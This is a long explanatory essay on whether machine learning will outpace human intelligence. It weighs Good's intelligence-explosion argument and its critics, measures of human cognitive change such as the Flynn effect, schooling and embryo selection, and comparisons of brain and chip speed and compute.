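# Will machine learning advance faster than human intelligence? The evidence for and against a speed advantage

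## What does it mean to say that machines will outpace human intelligence?

The idea that machines will one day advance faster than the human mind goes back at least to 1965. That year, the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, argued that a machine cleverer than any person would design even cleverer machines and leave people far behind. Today people mostly make the claim about machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn rules from examples instead of following rules written by engineers.

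Machine learning produces a model, which is a very large collection of numbers and a recipe for using them to calculate an output from an input. Training is the expensive stage. A computer feeds the model an example, measures how far the output is from the right one, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. After training, the numbers usually stay fixed while the model runs. A company can therefore train a model once, over weeks or months, and then run many copies of it at the same time.

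The language models behind chatbots read and write text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. They compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

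Much of the evidence about AI progress is given as doubling times. A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) each year. One that doubles every 6 months therefore grows fourfold a year, while one that doubles every 24 months grows by about 41%. Over ten years, the first grows about a millionfold and the second 32-fold.

### Speed, rate and acceleration

"Outpace" can mean at least three things. The speed claim is that machines think and learn faster than people, completing the same mental work in less time. The rate claim is that machines improve faster from year to year than people do. The acceleration claim is that machine improvement itself speeds up, because better machines do part of the work of making the next ones. People who argue about AI constantly switch between these claims, and often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

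A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any person but never gets better at it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) called merely faster thinking "weak superhumanity" and doubted that it would achieve much. He suggested that even a thousand years of dog thought, run at very high speed, might not produce one human insight.

Computer chips are an almost pure example of a high rate of improvement. Their capacity doubled roughly every two years for decades (Moore's law), which no human faculty has done. But the doubling did not get faster, and people kept it going. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) cites an economic estimate that semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and that the industry kept up the trend only by adding labour and money. Better chips may have helped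 engineers design the next ones, but not enough to raise the growth rate. A machine can also improve quickly while still being slower than a person. For example, a program that takes a month to complete a proof that a mathematician finishes in a day, and that halves its time every year, will need almost five years to catch up.

Acceleration without the other two is unusual but possible. Suppose slow machines take over some of the work of designing machines, and their yearly improvement rises from 0.1% in one decade to 0.2% in the next, then 0.4%, then 0.8%. People who improve by 1% a year would still be widening their lead after forty years. If the acceleration continues long enough, the rate claim also becomes true, so the claims are independent at a given moment but not indefinitely.

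The word "acceleration" is also ambiguous. Thorstad distinguishes absolute growth from relative growth. If something doubles every two years, its absolute growth speeds up because it adds more each year than the year before, but its percentage growth stays the same. The acceleration claim is only interesting in the relative sense, where doubling times shrink, because even a savings account with a fixed interest rate accelerates in the absolute sense.

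The claims can also reinforce one another. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats an explosion of speed and an explosion of intelligence as logically independent, then describes how they could combine. He takes the speed argument from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work. Once the designers are programs running on the new chips, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers grants that physics rules this out. A more practical weakness is that the calculation assumes chip factories speed up as much as the designers do.

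### Good's argument

Good's version does not depend on speed at all. Laid out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can. If people designed it, that includes machines better than itself.
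4. Each new machine is in turn a better designer than the last, so the process repeats.
5. The result is an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, and he thought it more likely than not that it would be built within the twentieth century. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, whose introduction Virginia Tech reissued in 2005, he predicted that the machine would probably incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry".

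The argument depends mainly on step 4. The definition in step 1 guarantees one round of improvement, since a machine that is better than every human designer can build something no human designer could. It doesn't establish how much better the second machine will be, or whether the third will gain as much again. Chalmers calls the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which states that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He lists three ways it could fail. Intelligence may have a ceiling, more intelligent systems may be no better at design, or returns may diminish, so that a 10% gain in one generation yields 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after.

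If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. If the first gain is 10% but each later gain is half the previous one, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the starting point. In both cases machines improve machines, and Good's first three steps hold. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong because the outcome depends on the returns to research, which he did not estimate.

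Later writers took the argument in different directions. Vinge stressed time, expecting each generation to build its successor "on a still-shorter time scale", and people's inability to foresee anything past that point, which he named the Singularity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, treated acceleration as a law of all technology, with or without machine designers. He claimed that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and so predicted about 20,000 years' worth of progress in the twenty-first century. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), objected that people were combining these theories even though their strong forms conflict. For instance, if minds smarter than ours take over research, nobody can extend today's smooth curves past that date. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*,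 then recast step 4 as a question about returns on reinvestment, by analogy with a nuclear pile. The key number in a pile, k, is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. Below 1 the reaction dies out, slightly above 1 it grows steadily, and well above 1 it explodes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, used an equation, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 6* gives as rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort going into improvement, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists it.

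In Bostrom's equation, growth is exponential if the machine supplies effort in proportion to its own intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant. For doubling times to shrink, recalcitrance has to fall, or effort has to rise faster than intelligence does. According to Thorstad, intelligence in Bostrom's illustrative model doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and approaches infinity at 18. A reader may fairly ask what it means for intelligence to double.

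### The missing scale

IQ can't measure how far a machine exceeds human intelligence, because it only ranks people against each other. Test publishers give a test to a large sample of people, set the average at 100, and spread the scores so that about two-thirds of people land between 85 and 115. An IQ of 130 means that someone did better than roughly 98 people in 100. It does not mean they are 30% more intelligent than average, because the scale has no zero and no unit. On the usual bell curve, only about one person in 76 billion would have an IQ of 200. That is some nine times the population of the Earth, so an IQ for a machine beyond human level would not correspond to any rank among actual people.

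The units of a benchmark score depend on which questions the benchmark includes, and the scale usually stops at 100%. A rise from 50% to 75% adds 25 times as many points as a rise from 98% to 99%, but both halve the error rate, so whether the first is the bigger improvement depends on the measure. *Can Intelligence Explode?*, by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), illustrates the problem with chess. If perfect play scores 1, a program's score I can climb steadily towards 1 without any explosion. If the same results are reported as 1/(1−I), scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000, and the program appears to be heading to infinity. Hutter thinks the original scale is more sensible for chess, and he is surely right, but that is a judgement about chess and not a measurement. Chalmers concedes that for any scale on which Good's argument succeeds, there is almost certainly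 another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails.

Hutter describes a universal scale of intelligence, though only a theoretical one. It gives every possible agent a number between 0 and 1, according to how well the agent would achieve goals averaged over all environments, with simpler environments counting for more. The top score belongs to an idealised agent called AIXI, which no computer can calculate, and Hutter admits that he does not know where humans would fall.

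The lack of an agreed unit for intelligence affects the three claims unequally. The speed claim still holds up because speed can be measured in seconds for both people and machines. Statements about who is ahead also hold up. For example, a program that beats every grandmaster still does so if its rating is converted to a logarithmic scale. Growth rates, however, depend on the scale chosen, which undermines the rate claim and, most of all, the acceleration claim, which concerns changes in a growth rate. One response is to ask about the effects of intelligence instead. In the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI researchers judged the feedback argument in terms of technological progress: once AI did nearly all research, progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. The typical answer gave the argument a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct.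 This is a better question, but "progress" has no agreed unit either, which also makes Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 years hard to check.

Test design adds a further distortion. The writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that benchmarks favour problems whose answers a computer can check automatically, and that developers now train models on that sort of problem. Rapid gains on such tests may be real but provide little evidence of progress in choosing a research question or noticing that an approach has failed.

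### Is there one thing to outpace?

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence is not a single dimension. In his view, this problem is more basic than the lack of a measure. He suggested trying to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. Squirrels remember where they left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but nobody concludes from this that they are more intelligent than humans. Kelly expected AI to bring many new kinds of mind, each strong in some respects and weak in others, because engineers cannot optimise everything at once.

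Kelly also denied that machine intelligence was growing exponentially, saying that only the inputs were. When he put this to Kurzweil, Kurzweil replied that each additional level of ability takes exponentially more computation, so levels arrive at a steady pace. Kelly took that as nearly an admission of defeat. The reply is better read as another example of the scale problem, since a steady climb in "levels" could be slow or explosive depending on what each level lets a machine do.

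The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered the main objection in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He accepts that comparing the "intelligence" of a Go program with that of a search engine is pointless. But he argues that a machine could exceed people in every dimension that matters, which would make it smarter even by Kelly's standard. The claim that machines will outpace people can then be assessed separately for each task, such as programming, proving theorems or diagnosing disease, using a different measure for each. Some of these measures, like chess ratings, apply to both people and machines.

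Chalmers rebuilds Good's argument along these lines without mentioning intelligence. He needs one capacity, G, such as programming ability, where having more of it makes a system proportionately better at creating systems with G. If there is such a capacity, it explodes, and so does any other capacity that rises with it. This gets around Kelly's objection but leaves open, for each ability, whether it does rise with G. Chalmers finds it more plausible that the ability to do science would than that the ability to be happy would.

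Kelly could therefore be right that no single machine will do everything better than we do, and the acceleration claim could still be true. It depends on whether machines, possibly many different ones, are good at the particular jobs involved in building better AI. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divides those jobs into improving AI software, designing better chips and producing more chips, and predicts that automation will reach software first and chip production last.

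## How fast does human intelligence improve?

Testing any version of the claim requires a figure for how fast people improve, and that figure depends on what is measured. Evolution took millions of years to double the size of the brain. Average intelligence test scores rose noticeably within a lifetime, and the wealth and recorded knowledge of societies now double within decades.

### Brain evolution

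Hominins, meaning humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the chimpanzee line, started out with brains of around 350 ml. Some seven million years later, in the late Old Stone Age, the average for *Homo sapiens* peaked at 1,499 ml, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, and it has shrunk a little since. That is just over two doublings, or one every 3.3 million years. Growth was faster over the past three million years, when brain volume rose from 450 ml to between 1,350 and 1,500 ml, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. That is a doubling in a little under two million years. Even at that rate, the average brain would grow by only about 0.05 ml, or one drop, per century.

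Human brain size grew in bursts. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined fourteen studies of fossil skulls and found two standstills, from about 3.2 to 2.0 and from 1.5 to 0.7 million years ago, each followed by a period of growth. He also found a typical change of 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, but these changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. If they had all been upward, the average would have risen by 15 standard deviations in a hundred generations, or about 2,500 years.

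Researchers disagree about what drove the bursts. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* cites the standstills as evidence against steady pressure within each species. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* reports that brains grew within species, and faster in the later ones, which would mean that brain evolution accelerated too.

Brain volume is a poor measure of intelligence. *Homo floresiensis*, a metre-tall hominin from Indonesia, made sophisticated tools with a brain of about 430 cubic centimetres. But the exact figures hardly matter here, because biological evolution improves human intelligence by effectively nothing over any period relevant to AI.

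### The rise and fall of test scores

Average scores on IQ tests rose through most of the twentieth century. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. Ordinary results don't show the rise, because publishers reset the average to 100 whenever they revise a test. Researchers can see it by giving the same people an old and a new version of a test, since they score higher on the old one, or by giving an identical test to people born in different years.

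Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, pooled 271 samples covering almost four million people in 31 countries. Between 1909 and 2013, IQ scores rose by 2.8 points a decade, or nearly 30 points in all. A person with an average score in 2013 would have outscored roughly 97% of people in 1909. The pace varied from 0.8 points a decade early in the century to 7.2 from the 1920s to 1935, then 3.0 from the late 1940s to 1976 and 2.3 after that. Scores on reasoning tests that need almost no prior knowledge ("fluid" intelligence) rose about twice as much as scores on tests of vocabulary and general knowledge ("crystallised" intelligence), which almost stopped rising after 1987.

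In some countries, scores have since fallen. Norway has the clearest data, because nearly all young men there took a test for military service. Reason magazine reported that the average rose from 99.5 for men born in 1962 to 102.3 for those born in 1975, then fell to 99.4 for those born in 1989. Some researchers suspected that the cause was genetic and that less able parents were having more children.

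Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg tested this idea by comparing brothers in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018). A genetic decline of that kind would show up as a difference between families, but it would not make younger brothers score worse than older ones, since being born later doesn't give a child worse genes. The rise, the turning point and the fall all appeared within families. Bratsberg (2019) explains in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* that a simpler comparison of brothers found a much smaller decline than the comparison between families. The two matched once the researchers allowed for changing birth-order effects, for the tendency of high scorers' brothers to score closer to average, and for a growing number of missing scores. Since both methods found a rise followed by a fall, a genetic explanation looks very weak. The sibling data don't show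 which change in Norwegian life was responsible.

Intelligence test scores may also have declined in the United States. ScienceAlert's *Are Americans Actually Getting Dumber?* describes an analysis of 394,378 people who took an online test during a 13-year period. The analysis found signs of decline, but scores for mentally rotating three-dimensional objects improved.

### Is general intelligence rising?

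People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a tendency psychologists summarise with a statistic called *g*, for general cognitive ability. If *g* had driven the Flynn effect, scores should have risen most on the tests most closely tied to it, but Pietschnig and Voracek found the reverse. The size of the rise is also a reason for doubt. Taken at face value, a rise of nearly 30 points means that an average person from 1909 would score a little over 70 today. That is close to a common threshold for intellectual disability, and it is implausible that half the population was at or below that level.

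*Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* (Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree, 2025) reexamines the Norwegian test, which the armed forces have kept unchanged since 1954. The rise in scores until 1993 came mainly from one of the test's three parts, in which men complete patterns of figures. The later fall came mainly from the other two parts, which test vocabulary and arithmetic. The researchers attribute neither trend to *g*. A test can also become harder even if its questions stay the same. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* cites one team that blames the Norwegian decline partly on outdated vocabulary items and partly on people's reliance on digital tools for calculation.

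The newest studies confirm that the gains are uneven. *To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) analysed the scores of 1,187 twins from Louisville, Kentucky, who were tested repeatedly between 1957 and 1999. Scores rose by about three points a decade, but on eight of eleven subtests the gain was larger or smaller than the subtest's link to general intelligence (*g*) would predict. A meta-analysis of more than 3,000 score changes up to 2025, *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, found trends ranging from a loss of 1.1 points a decade to a gain of 3.0, depending on the ability. It also warns that the tests do not measure quite the same thing in different decades, which limits what anyone can conclude from such trends.

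Older people have gained too. *Executive function Flynn effects are independent of psychometric g in aging populations* (Andrzejewski, Fries and Pietschnig, 2026) compared 128,610 Europeans aged 50 and over who joined a survey between 2005 and 2022. Later groups scored 0.9 to 4.0 points higher per decade, with the largest gain in naming as many animals as possible in a minute and the smallest in basic arithmetic. According to SHARE-ERIC's *Europe's older adults are getting smarter each generation*, the gains shrank considerably once the researchers adjusted for age and schooling.

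Giangrande and colleagues object to calling such gains "hollow". They note that iodine deficiency and brain injuries also affect some abilities more than others, and nobody dismisses that damage because it fails to track *g*. This is fair, and people probably did get better at some kinds of abstract thinking. But three points a decade likely overstates how fast general ability grew in the twentieth century, and the current rate in rich countries could well be zero.

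### Schooling

Pupils who stay in school longer have higher IQs, partly because able pupils choose to stay. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, looked for the effect of schooling itself, using data on more than 600,000 people. They separated the results by method:

- Some studies compare people who had similar test scores early on but then spent different amounts of time in education. Each extra year added 1.2 points.
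- Others use laws that forced pupils to stay longer. Here the average was 2.1 points a year. Norway, for example, added two years of compulsory schooling in the 1960s, with some municipalities starting before others, and the gain there was about 3.7 points for each year.
- A further group compares children born on either side of the cutoff date for starting school, who are almost the same age but a year apart in schooling. The gain was 5.2 points.

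The last figure is the least useful for measuring lasting improvement, because Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that followed those children into adulthood. The 1.2-point figure may overstate the effect of education because early tests measure ability imperfectly. Of two teenagers with the same score, the one who later goes to university was probably a little abler to begin with. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* makes this objection and questions whether higher education raises intelligence at all. The studies of school-leaving laws avoid both problems and found the effect still present around age 70, so about two points a year seems the best estimate.

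Here too, the gains may be narrow. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, linked longer schooling to particular skills but not to *g* among 1,091 people tested at ages 11 and 70. Nor does anyone know whether the gains add up over many years of schooling. If they do, a country that lengthened the average education by one year every decade would gain about two points a decade. That gain would be part of the Flynn effect, not an addition to it, and it would end when people could not reasonably stay in school any longer.

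### Embryo selection

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. A laboratory can add up the small effects of many genetic variants in each embryo to get a polygenic score, which predicts a trait such as height or IQ, and the parents can pick the embryo with the highest score. Compared with choosing at random, the expected gain in IQ points is roughly

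15 × √(R²/2) × k

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. R² is the share of IQ differences between people that the score predicts, and it is halved because siblings differ less genetically than strangers do. The last term, k, is the number of standard deviations by which the best of several embryos typically exceeds the average: 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. With ten embryos and an R² of 5%, the gain is 3.7 points. An R² of 10% gives 5.2 points, and doubling the number of embryos to twenty raises that only to 6.3.

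Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* that selecting embryos for IQ would gain about 2.5 points with the polygenic scores then available. In 2024, the Guardian reported that an American start-up, Heliospect Genomics, was promising clients more than six points. To achieve that by choosing among ten embryos, the score would have to explain around 14% of the variation in IQ (an R² of 0.14).

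These gains have been calculated rather than observed. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, describes polygenic screening as experimental and notes that most of the data come from modelling. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a study of breast cancer risk, points out that polygenic scores predict less well within families than in the general population, so the formula probably overestimates the gain. Even six points per 28-year generation is only about two points a decade, which is slower than the average Flynn effect, and only the selected children would benefit. If one child in fifty were born through this kind of selection, the national average would rise by about a tenth of a point per generation.

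### Progress with the same brains

Most human progress has not required better brains. In 1614, the Scottish mathematician John Napier published tables of logarithms, which let an astronomer replace a long multiplication with an addition and a few look-ups. Astronomers could then calculate far faster with the same brains. Writing had already let people build on the work of earlier generations, and scientific journals later let strangers check each other's results.

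Societies can also put more people to work on a problem. UNESCO counted 13.7% more full-time-equivalent researchers worldwide in 2018 than in 2014, or over 3% growth a year. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2021) estimated that the number of scientific publications has grown by about 4% a year over the long run, doubling every 17 years. Papers are a crude measure of knowledge, and in many fields each new discovery takes more effort than it used to. Income per person is a broader measure, though it leaves out a lot that matters. In the United States, it has grown by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, doubling every 35 years.

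Collective progress has also accelerated in percentage terms. World income per person grew by well under 0.1% a year for most of history, then much faster from the nineteenth century. But growth has not kept accelerating in the countries that industrialised first. The American rate has stayed near 2% a year for about 150 years, despite railways, electricity, antibiotics and computers.

This collective rate is the fairest one to compare with yearly progress in AI. A new language model is better than the last because thousands of people designed chips, collected data and ran experiments. Comparing their combined output with the change in one person's IQ would heavily bias the result in favor of machines.

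### Does progress made with AI count as human?

If Napier's logarithm tables count as human progress, a mathematician's results with an AI assistant probably should too. But if everything people do with AI counts, the claim that machines will outpace people becomes almost impossible to confirm, because a person can always match the machine by passing on its answer. It is more useful to compare a person and an AI working together with the AI working alone. The difference is the person's contribution, which can be negative. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone reviewed 106 experiments and found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations did better at creating content than at making decisions. The AI systems in those experiments were much weaker than current ones.

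Better performance with AI does not always carry over to work without it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than students who practised without AI, but scored 17% lower in a later exam where no one could use it. Another group used a version that gave hints instead of answers. They did even better in practice, and scored about the same in the exam as students who had practised without AI.

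Adults can learn less when they use AI to help with an unfamiliar task. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library they didn't know. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for those without. People who asked the assistant for explanations tended to learn more than those who had it write the code.

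Existing skills may also fade. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before. The study was not a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

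People can build skills with AI that is designed to teach. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Gregory Kestin and colleagues reported that 194 physics students at Harvard learned more from a specially designed AI tutor than from a well-taught class, and in less time. The students took their tests straight after the lessons, so the trial doesn't show how much they remembered months later.

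This evidence suggests that people learn from AI when using it requires them to think, and lose practice when they leave the thinking to it. Leaving the thinking to AI takes less effort, so rising output from people who use it is weak evidence that their own abilities are improving.

### Which human rate to use

The speed claim is about a single mind at work, so it should be compared with how quickly a brain thinks and how much it learns from a few examples. A year of schooling gives only a rough idea of that learning. The rate claim should be compared with the Flynn effect if it is about individuals, or with collective progress if it is about humanity. The acceleration claim should be compared with the change in the collective growth rate.

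| Human change | Rate | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Brain size | Doubled every 2 to 3 million years | Rate claim, for inherited ability |
| IQ test scores | +2.8 points a decade from 1909 to 2013; since falling in some countries | Rate claim, for individuals |
| One more year of school | +1 to 5 points, probably about 2 | Speed claim, as a rough guide to learning |
| Embryo selection | Perhaps +2.5 to 6 points per generation among selected children; untested | Rate claim, for future generations |
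| Collective progress | US income per person about +2% a year; scientific publications about +4% | Rate claim, for humanity |
| Change in collective growth | From under 0.1% a year before 1800 to about 2% in the US, then steady | Acceleration claim |
| People working with AI | No agreed rate | None, unless the AI's own contribution is subtracted |

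## Do machines think and learn faster than brains?

Current language models write far faster than people, and during training they process more text in a day than a person encounters in a lifetime. But they need much more text than a child does to learn a language, and once training ends, they learn little that lasts.

### Neurons and chips

A neuron signals by firing, or sending a brief electrical pulse along a fibre to other neurons. A typical neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, fires only a few times a second, according to Zheng and Meister (2024) in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. An AI chip runs about two billion clock cycles a second, several hundred million times as many. *Is artificial consciousness achievable* (2024) adds that nerve signals travel more slowly than sound, while computer signals approach the speed of light. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals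 at around 100 metres a second, so computer signals travel more than a million times faster.

Neither ratio is a good measure of thinking speed. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another, and they all work at the same time. If every neuron fired once a second, about 100 trillion signals would cross synapses in that second. A chip needs a great many operations to produce anything useful. As a rule of thumb, a language model performs two arithmetic operations per token for each of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model that uses 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 200 billion operations to write one token.

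If a language model writes 100 tokens a second, or about 75 words, its chip goes through some 20 million clock cycles per token. A person giving a talk at a comfortable 160 words a minute produces about 3.6 tokens a second. The model therefore produces words about 28 times as fast as the person, a much smaller lead than the chip's several-hundred-million-fold lead in cycles.

When a model writes, the chip often spends more time fetching the model's parameters from memory than doing arithmetic. It has to fetch them for every token, and it can't begin the next token until it has finished the last. Reading is faster because the whole text is available from the start, so the chip can process many tokens in parallel. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) cites a human reading speed of about 238 words a minute for non-fiction. At that speed, a person would take about seven hours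 to read a book of 100,000 words, which a model can process in about a minute.

Slow neurons do limit how many steps a brain can quickly carry out in sequence. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued in 2012 that the limit is about a hundred, and that machines might gain from using much longer sequences. People get around the limit by thinking for longer and writing down intermediate results, which also takes time.

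### How much compute matches a brain?

If clock rates mislead, total calculation may be a better basis for comparison. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain*, consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods:

- The mechanistic method counts what the brain's parts do. Between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second, and if imitating the effect of each one takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.
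- The functional method takes a part of the brain that software can already approximate, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales up to the whole.
- The limit method starts from energy. Physics sets a minimum cost for erasing one bit of information (Landauer's principle). At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts would pay for at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second, which caps the number of operations if each erases at least one bit.
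- The communication method infers computing capacity from how much information moves around the brain. Carlsmith mentions it mainly to encourage further work.

Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic estimates. He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. These figures estimate the computing power that would suffice with the right software, which nobody may know how to write. They do not measure what the brain does, and he describes them as back-of-the-envelope calculations in a field without a consensus.

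Earlier estimates differed even more. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, the computer scientist Sotala (2012) listed figures from 10¹¹ to 10²⁵. They varied partly because some were for copying the brain in detail and others only for matching its performance.

The best AI chips now have a theoretical peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at low numerical precision. With ideal software and no memory delays, one such chip could run the brain's computation 100 times faster than the brain does if that computation takes 10¹³ FLOP per second, or 100 times slower if it takes 10¹⁷. This range is too wide to determine which is faster. But a large data centre holds many thousands of these chips, so machines are unlikely to lack the raw computing power.

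### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister measured how much information human behaviour carries. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A skilled typist copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit, so typing conveys about 10 bits a second. Typists slow down sharply when the text is random characters, which suggests that their fingers are not what limits their speed.

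Other activities give similar results. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record holder memorised his in roughly 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second. The rate was almost 18 bits a second for memorising a shuffled pack of cards and 28 to 45 for reading. The headline figure is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

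A person's overall information throughput is about 10 bits a second, but the eyes alone take in over a billion, about 100 million times as much. Zheng and Meister say they can't explain the gap. They calculate that a single cortical neuron can transmit information at about the same rate as a whole person.

The estimate of 10 bits a second depends on what counts as an action. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains that striking a key harder adds nothing to a typist's information rate, because the text stays the same. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the result "airtight" for conscious tasks, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025), but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. He and J. Andrew Pruszynski argued that controlling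 movement occupies most of the nervous system's neurons. This is a good objection to calling 10 bits a second the speed of the brain, but it matters less for a comparison with language models, which don't have to control a body.

Measured the same way as a typist, a model that writes 75 words a second produces about 375 bits a second, roughly 37 times the human rate. This is a real advantage in fluency, but the measure ignores quality, so a mathematician who thinks for a week and then writes one correct line has a rate of nearly zero.

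### A day's writing in seconds or hours

A writer who finishes 2,000 words in an eight-hour day, including time spent thinking and revising, produces about 2,700 tokens. At 100 tokens a second, a middling speed for a commercial service, a model would produce the same amount in about 27 seconds.

Many models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The user may never see this reasoning, but it takes as long to generate as any other text, so the model's speed advantage depends on how much reasoning the task requires.

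| Reasoning before the 2,000 words | Time for the model | Compared with eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 seconds | About 1,070 times faster |
| 100,000 tokens | 17 minutes | 28 times faster |
| 1 million tokens | 2.8 hours | 2.9 times faster |
| 3 million tokens | 8.3 hours | Slightly slower |

Some specialised chips can reach 1,000 tokens a second, which would cut every time in the table to a tenth. Waiting for a web page, a test or a person's reply would add time that faster chips couldn't reduce. The comparison also assumes that the model's text is as good as the writer's. If the text needs an hour of correction, that hour should be added to the model's time.

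Extra copies increase output in a different way. A thousand copies could write a thousand such documents in the time one copy takes to write one, but they would not necessarily finish a single document any sooner. Sotala uses Amdahl's law to make this point. If a fraction f of a job can be split among n processors, the job runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 1,000 copies can split 90% of the work between them, they finish the whole job only 9.9 times faster. If they can split half of it, they finish just under twice as fast. Copies can easily divide up a search of a thousand archives, but they can hardly divide a proof in which each step depends on the one before. Sotala also gives the usual reply, from the computer scientist John Gustafson, that people with more processors tend to take on larger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner.

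However, even a small gain in each copy's speed adds up. Sotala calculates that a mind running 10% faster than an otherwise equal rival gains more than an extra month every year.

### Copying a trained mind

A human worker takes nine months to gestate and then two or three decades to raise and educate. Sotala cites an American estimate that the first 18 years cost $216,000 to $252,000. Copying a digital mind would take very little time, and the only cost would be the hardware to run it on. Sotala was writing about hypothetical machines with general intelligence, but his argument already applies to language models.

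Training a model takes far more computation than using it, so the machines that trained it can then run many copies. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition program that took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train and needs 10¹⁰ to classify one picture, a billionth as much. For language models, the usual estimate is six operations per parameter for each training token and two for each token generated. The compute used to train a model on 15 trillion tokens could therefore generate 45 trillion. If training took 90 days, the same machines could in principle run about 58,000 copies continuously, each generating 100 tokens a second. The real number would be lower because chips run less efficiently when generating text than when training.

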